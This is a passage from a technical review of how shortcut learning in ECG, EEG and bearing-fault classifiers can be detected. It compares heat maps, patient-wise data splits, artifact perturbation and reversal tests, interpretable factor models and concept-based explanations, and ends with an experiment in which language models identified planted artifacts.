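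Averages can hide this harm. Across all trials, the boxes reduced errors from 24.3% to 12.5%, because only a tenth of the trials had a misplaced box. Similarly, in maintenance, if a model correctly detects a worn bearing but an unfaithful map marks an unrelated frequency, the engineer may cancel a necessary repair. But engineers usually have more than the five seconds these participants had, so they may be less easily misled.

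### Researchers who judge their own maps

Papers on fault detection commonly involve no users. The researchers look at a few heat maps themselves and declare that the maps match engineering knowledge. In *Fault Diagnosis using eXplainable AI*, Brito, Susto and colleagues (2022) trained a small convolutional network to recognise seven machine conditions from the vibration spectrum. They tested it on a bearing that had run until its outer ring failed, and the network's best average accuracy was 98.1%. They made a Grad-CAM map for one randomly chosen signal from each class. The map for the damaged bearing highlighted the high frequencies at which the metal resonated, and they concluded that this matched a specialist's manual analysis.

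The researchers may well be right about that signal, but nobody had to use the map to make a decision. They already knew that the outer ring was damaged, and they don't describe any specialist examining the map without knowing this.

The agreement was also partly due to how the training data was made. Brito and colleagues created the training examples of each fault by adding its textbook frequencies to recordings of the machine in its current condition. Those frequencies were the main difference between the classes, so a network could hardly learn to tell the classes apart without using them.

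It is also hard to see which map the researchers would have counted as a failure. The map for the healthy bearing spread over many frequencies, which they considered natural because there was no fault to find. The map for a healthy gearbox concentrated on the frequency at which the gear teeth meet, and they considered that normal too.

In a user test of the same network, engineers would have seen each signal and the network's classification but not the correct answer, and only half of them would have seen the map. The test would have included the signals the network got wrong, about 19 of the 969 test signals for the bearing, and compared how many of these errors engineers caught with and without the map.

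### A study that would answer the question

Whether an explanation helps depends on the task as much as on the display. In Müller's review, heat maps usually helped people judge the image only when the model was right, and judge the model only when it was wrong. A study of shortcuts should therefore ask engineers to judge both the machine and the model.

The researchers would train two networks on vibration signals from the same set of bearings. The sound network would learn from healthy and damaged bearings recorded with both types of motor drive. The shortcut network would learn from damaged bearings recorded with one drive and healthy bearings recorded with the other, so it could tell them apart by the drive's electrical noise. To confirm that only the shortcut network responds to this noise, the researchers would add one drive's noise to recordings made with the other. They would then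 select alarms so that both networks were right equally often, since engineers could otherwise distinguish the networks by their accuracy.

Practising vibration analysts would see each alarm with the signal, its envelope spectrum and the machine's speed, and half of the alarms would also have an attribution map. In the first part, the analysts would only decide whether to send a mechanic, with no hint that a model might be unsound. In the second, they would say whether each alarm was based on damage or on something else. A simple score for the second part is

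$$D = P(\text{"something else"} \mid \text{shortcut network}) - P(\text{"something else"} \mid \text{sound network}).$$

Suppose that without maps, analysts question 30% of the shortcut network's alarms and 20% of the sound network's, so $D$ is 0.10. If maps raise the first figure to 60% and leave the second at 20%, $D$ rises to 0.40 and the maps have helped analysts distinguish the two networks. If maps raise the figures to 60% and 50%, $D$ is still 0.10, because suspicion of both networks has risen by the same 30 percentage points.

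Such a study need not be large. Suppose each analyst judges 20 alarms from each network with maps and 20 without, and the benefit of the maps varies between analysts with a standard deviation of 0.15. About 26 analysts, fewer people than took part in the Siemens experiment, would then give an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of 0.15 in $D$.

An analyst who has recognised a shortcut once will probably recognise it again, even without a map. The study should therefore use several shortcuts, with different ones for alarms shown with maps and alarms shown without them. One shortcut could come from the press network that Kraus and colleagues trained to confuse speed with defects.

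The shortcuts should also differ in how easy they are to recognise. Noise from a motor drive can appear as a sharp line at a frequency unrelated to the bearing, so an analyst who saw that line marked on a frequency map would have good reason to object. Remounting a sensor changes how strongly the ringing comes through, so the map might mark the same frequencies as it would for real damage. Maps could plausibly expose the first shortcut but make the second more convincing, so the researchers should report results for each separately.

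## Other ways to find the same errors

A developer who suspects an artifact can change it in the recording and see whether the model's output changes, which is more direct evidence than a heat map. Errors that nobody suspects are more likely to surface when the model is run on data from new patients, hospitals or machines, although a drop in accuracy is not enough to identify the cause. Interpretable models can avoid some artifact errors, but how much accuracy they lose depends on the task.

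### Splitting by patient or by bearing

Developers can keep all recordings of one patient or bearing in the same set if they know which recordings belong together, even without a theory about artifacts. Ifat, Mridul and Bhuiyan (2026), in *Patient-wise evaluation of sleep-disorder classifiers on the CAP Sleep Database*, re-implemented four published methods that use overnight recordings to classify people as healthy or as having one of four sleep disorders. When parts of the same night could fall in both training and test data, balanced accuracy was between 0.680 and 0.991. With each patient in only one set, it fell to between 0.177 and 0.415, compared with 0.2 for guessing.

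This split does not remove a difference in equipment between the groups. Nine of the 15 healthy people slept with recording systems other than the main one, compared with two of the 79 patients. A model that recognised those systems could pick out most of the healthy people, and it would work equally well on healthy people it had never seen. Ifat and colleagues converted all recordings to the same sampling rate, filters and amplitude range. Simple features identified a healthy person's recording system perfectly before the conversion (AUC 1.000) and still fairly well after it (0.852). Age was also a problem, because age alone reached a balanced accuracy of 0.504, compared with 0.572 for the best model.

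The test also needs enough people. A worked example in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) uses EEG-like data. The model classified 71% of segments from new people correctly, but its accuracy for individuals ranged from 50% to 95%, so a test on five people could easily give a badly wrong estimate.

### New hospitals, devices and machines

Testing a model at another site can expose a shortcut that every recording from the original site shares. But accuracy can drop for several reasons, as in the Chagas contest, where patients and equipment changed together. Similarly, Vieira and colleagues point out that testing a fault-detection model on a different rig rules out leakage but also changes the signals so much that the task becomes considerably harder.

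A stable AUC can be misleading too. Suppose a network adds 0.7 to the disease score of any recording with 50 Hz hum. At a new hospital where every recording has that hum, every score rises by 0.7, so the ranking of the patients and the AUC stay the same. The hospital would see more false alarms, but a test that reported only the AUC would not reveal the shortcut.

Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026) built a similar case with EEGs in *PhysioTRACE*. An EEG machine measures each electrode's voltage against a reference, such as a single electrode or the average of all of them. The researchers used recordings in three versions, each with a different reference. They fitted one classifier to data in which one reference usually accompanied abnormal EEGs, and a control classifier to data without that link. Removing the information about the reference from the underlying network changed the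 AUC on ordinary tests by less than 0.002, even when the reference differed from the one in training, so those tests did not reveal the shortcut.

The shortcut became visible when they reversed the link between reference and diagnosis. They used the same test recordings but gave each one a new weight,

$$w_i \propto \frac{\pi(y_i,u_i)}{\hat p(y_i,u_i)},$$

where $\hat p$ is the actual share of recordings with diagnosis $y_i$ and reference $u_i$, and $\pi$ is the desired share. If 40% of the recordings are abnormal with reference A and the reversed pattern calls for 10%, each of them counts a quarter as much as before. The first classifier's AUC fell by about 0.2 between the original and the reversed pattern, while the control's barely moved.

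This method needs some recordings of every combination. It would not work for the German and Brazilian recordings in the Chagas data, because no German recording has a positive label to give more weight to.

The result is also harder to interpret when the equipment is linked to the kind of patient. Mussabayeva and colleagues compared two ECG machines at one site, where 82% of the recordings from one machine were normal, compared with 29% from the other. In the reversal test, a classifier built on one pretrained network lost 0.023 more AUC than its control, and one built on another network lost 0.060. But a model given only the patient's age and sex and the year of recording lost 0.061, so the networks may have responded to differences between the patients rather than the machines.

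### Segments that should contain no information

Another check is to train a classifier only on parts of the signal that should contain no information about the correct label. If the classifier still does better than chance, something about the recording correlates with the label.

*Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) found that a classifier could predict something about the prompt from the two seconds before people began to imagine saying a word or a single speech sound. This was partly because words and single sounds were easy to tell apart, with an accuracy of 0.84. When the researchers kept only the single sounds, the effect in those two seconds shrank by 53%, and the effect during imagined speech disappeared, going from 0.029 above chance to 0.002 below it. Participants may already have known the prompt during the two seconds, which could explain part of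 the remaining effect.

For an ECG, the closest equivalent is the pause between the T wave and the next P wave, when a healthy heart is electrically quiet. A classifier that identified Chagas patients from these pauses alone would probably be using hum or some other property of the recording. The researchers would have to cut all the pauses to the same length, because longer pauses indicate a slower heart rate. They would also have to leave out patients with atrial fibrillation, whose hearts are never electrically quiet. In a factory, engineers could use sensor signals recorded while the machine stands still.

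A positive result shows that a shortcut is available, but not that the original model uses it. The ECG network that lost only 0.023 in the reversal test contained clearer information about the machine than the one that lost 0.060 (AUC 0.96 against 0.90).

### Changing the suspected artifact

A developer can test whether a model uses an artifact by adding, removing or replacing it in a recording and running the model again. When Mussabayeva and colleagues changed only the reference of an EEG, the classifier with the shortcut changed its decision for 44.5% of recordings. The control classifier did so for 13.8%, because altering a recording disturbs any model to some extent. Without the control, the researchers would have overestimated the effect of the shortcut.

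In *Mixed Signals*, Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza (2026) trained three ECG networks on data with a planted artifact, which appeared in 98% of recordings with a recent or old heart attack and 2% of the others. Changing only the artifact reversed 81% of the heart attack diagnoses when it was mains hum, 91% when it was a calibration pulse at the start of the recording, and 75% when it was a filter that removed fine detail.

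They deliberately chose networks that cleaning the recordings would not fix. A network that has learned to treat hum as a sign of a heart attack has probably also learned to treat its absence as a sign that there is none, so it may miss heart attacks in clean recordings. A developer should therefore add the artifact to healthy patients' recordings as well as remove it from sick patients' recordings.

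This kind of test needs little data, and none from a new hospital, but someone has to suspect the artifact and be able to imitate it. Mains hum is easy to add to a recording, but the effect of a slightly misplaced electrode is much harder to simulate.

### An ECG model with 21 factors

In *Improving explainability of deep neural network-based electrocardiogram interpretation using variational auto-encoders* (2022), van de Leur, Bos and colleagues describe a model that first compresses the median beat of an ECG into a few numbers, called factors. The compression uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network in two halves. The encoder turns the beat $x$ into factors $z$, and the decoder redraws the beat, $\hat x$, from those factors. Training such a network amounts to minimising

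$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big).$$

The first term penalises differences between the original and the redrawn beat. The second, weighted by $\beta$, pushes the factors towards independent normal distributions, so that each one ideally controls a separate property of the beat. After the model was trained on 1.1 million ECGs, 21 factors carried useful information.

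To see what a factor means, a user starts from an average beat, changes that factor alone and watches the decoder redraw the beat. One factor mainly shifts the P wave, for example, which changes the PR interval. A standard statistical model then makes the diagnosis from the factors. Its AUC was close to that of an ordinary network:

| Task | Factor model | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional ECG diagnoses | 0.94 | 0.96 |
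| Low ejection fraction | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Death within one year | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The factors showed that the model for low ejection fraction gave weight to raised ST segments, which often indicate a heart attack in progress. Heart attacks in progress are common in a large hospital but rare among people who come for screening, so the model might do worse in screening.

The model is only partly interpretable. The encoder is an ordinary neural network, as in the EEG model of Barnett and colleagues. For ejection fraction and mortality, the final step combined many decision trees, and the researchers needed Shapley values to explain it.

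Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, found a larger loss of accuracy with a similar approach. They trained the autoencoder on ECGs from Boston and Brazil and tested the models on the Boston data.

| Model | Error in estimated age (years) | AUC for sex | AUC for death within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
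| Network, full ten seconds | 7.50 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Network, median beat | 7.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Network, beat redrawn from factors | 8.33 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Linear model on the factors | 10.04 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The AUC for predicting death fell by 0.11 in total. Reducing the recording to a median beat lowered it by 0.03, compressing that beat lowered it by another 0.03, and replacing the network with a linear model lowered it by 0.05. This may explain much of the difference from the earlier study, in which the ordinary network also received only the median beat and the factor model for mortality was not linear.

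Some of the lost accuracy may have come from shortcuts. Patlatzoglou and colleagues note that the compression discards fine detail such as muscle activity, which a model could use as a shortcut, and pacemaker spikes, which can be medically informative. A median beat contains little mains hum, so a factor model is unlikely to learn the hum shortcut in the Chagas data, but it could still learn an artifact that changes the shape of the beat, such as one caused by a filter setting.

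### Vibration concepts

Concept-based explanations test whether a network responds to a property that an expert has defined. For bearings, Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts*, defined the property as ringing that repeats at a fault frequency $f$. They simulated it as

$$x(t)=\sum_k a\,h\!\left(t-\frac{k}{f}\right)+\text{noise},\qquad h(t)=e^{-t/\tau}\cos(2\pi f_{\text{res}}t)\ \text{ for } t\ge 0.$$

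Each impact sets off a burst of ringing that has frequency $f_{\text{res}}$ and dies away at a rate set by $\tau$. For the outer ring of the bearing described earlier, $f$ is 108 per second, so a new burst starts every 9.3 milliseconds.

They fed the network 200 simulated signals with the correct repetition rate and 200 with random rates. A linear classifier then learned to separate the two groups by the network's internal activity just before its output. This gives a direction $v$ that stands for "repeats at the fault frequency". For a set $X$ of real signals with that fault, the score is the share for which a small step in this direction would raise the network's fault output $F$:

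$$S=\frac{\big|\{x\in X:\nabla F(x)\cdot v>0\}\big|}{|X|}.$$

The score means little if the linear classifier cannot separate the two groups. Of five network designs, only two passed this check on all the datasets, although the others were often just as accurate at finding faults.

On naturally worn Paderborn bearings, one of those two networks scored about 80% for outer ring faults and much lower for inner ring faults. It correctly identified 89% of the outer ring signals but only 60% of the inner ring ones, so the low score reflected a real weakness. On bearings with artificial damage, both networks scored around 50% or lower. They were mostly using something other than the fault frequency, but the method cannot show what. They may have used the identity of each bearing, since Decker and colleagues appear to have split the data by segment.

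An engineer could define an artifact as a concept in the same way, for instance by simulating the noise of a motor drive. But finding the artifact in a network's internal activity does not show that the network relies on it. *ICON decomposition* (2026), a study of image networks, found a planted microscope artifact in the early layers of both a network that relied on it and one that did not. Three other concept methods showed only subtle and inconsistent differences between the two networks.

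### Similar training signals

*An interpretable deep learning method for bearing fault diagnosis* (Lu, Bray and colleagues, 2023) explains a diagnosis by retrieving training signals for which the network produced a similar heat map. The method computes and stores a Grad-CAM map over the envelope spectrum of every training signal. It then compares a new signal's map with the stored maps for the same diagnosis and displays the four closest signals. One version compares the maps across the whole spectrum, and another compares only narrow bands around the expected fault frequency and its first two multiples.

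To test whether the retrieved signals matter, the researchers removed the 40% of training signals whose maps were, on average, closest to those of the test signals, and retrained the network. Accuracy was 93.4% with the whole-spectrum version and 92.8% with the narrow bands, compared with 98.9% after removing a random 40%. The removed signals were therefore important to the network as a whole, but this does not show that the four signals on the screen determined any particular diagnosis.

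The study used only six bearings and split their recordings into short windows, so the closest match could come from the same bearing as the new signal. An engineer might then think the signals look alike because they share a fault, when they only share a bearing. The narrow-band version also ignores everything outside the fault frequencies, so it cannot reveal when the network relies on an artifact elsewhere in the spectrum.

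Such a display could be more useful for finding shortcuts if it listed the bearing, sensor and recording date beside each match. An engineer could then see at once whether all four matches came from the same bearing or the same day.

### Validation or explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current methods cannot reliably explain decisions about individual patients, and that thorough validation is a more direct way to make a model safe. Evidence from signal data mostly supports them. Splitting data by patient or bearing exposed very large errors, while no ECG or EEG study has shown that heat maps help clinicians reject an output based on an artifact. But the EEG reference experiment showed that a conventional external test can also miss a shortcut. Validation should therefore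 include tests that alter the artifact or reverse its link with the diagnosis.

Rudin argues in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models* (2019) that a separate explanation can never be completely faithful to a complex model, and that interpretable models are not necessarily less accurate. The accuracy argument is stronger for bearings than for ECGs. Engineers know which bearing frequencies to measure, and a random forest using such measurements did better than the best neural network on new Case Western bearings. That supports using meaningful inputs, although a large random forest is hard to follow. With ECGs, the factor model lost little accuracy on conventional diagnoses, but the linear version lost a lot when predicting death. Nobody knows how much of that loss came from removing medical information and how much from removing shortcuts.

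Defenders of attribution answer that a heat map can suggest which artifact to test for. This is plausible for developers, who can check a suspicion by altering the recording. Vielhaben and colleagues planted noise in spoken digits, and their frequency maps pointed to it. But *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information* (Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies that found such explanations ineffective for detecting shortcuts.

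Besides attribution, language models can also suggest what a network may be wrongly relying on. Varam and colleagues told three language models that an ECG network did worse at a second hospital, especially on heart attacks, and that the network should not rely on anything that did not come from the heart. The language models could examine recordings from that hospital and run the network up to 30 times. Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3 correctly identified all three planted artifacts, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash identified two. In a fourth case, the second hospital simply had sicker patients, and none of the language models blamed an artifact. The researchers ran each case only once per model, and their prompt hinted at the kind of problem to look for.
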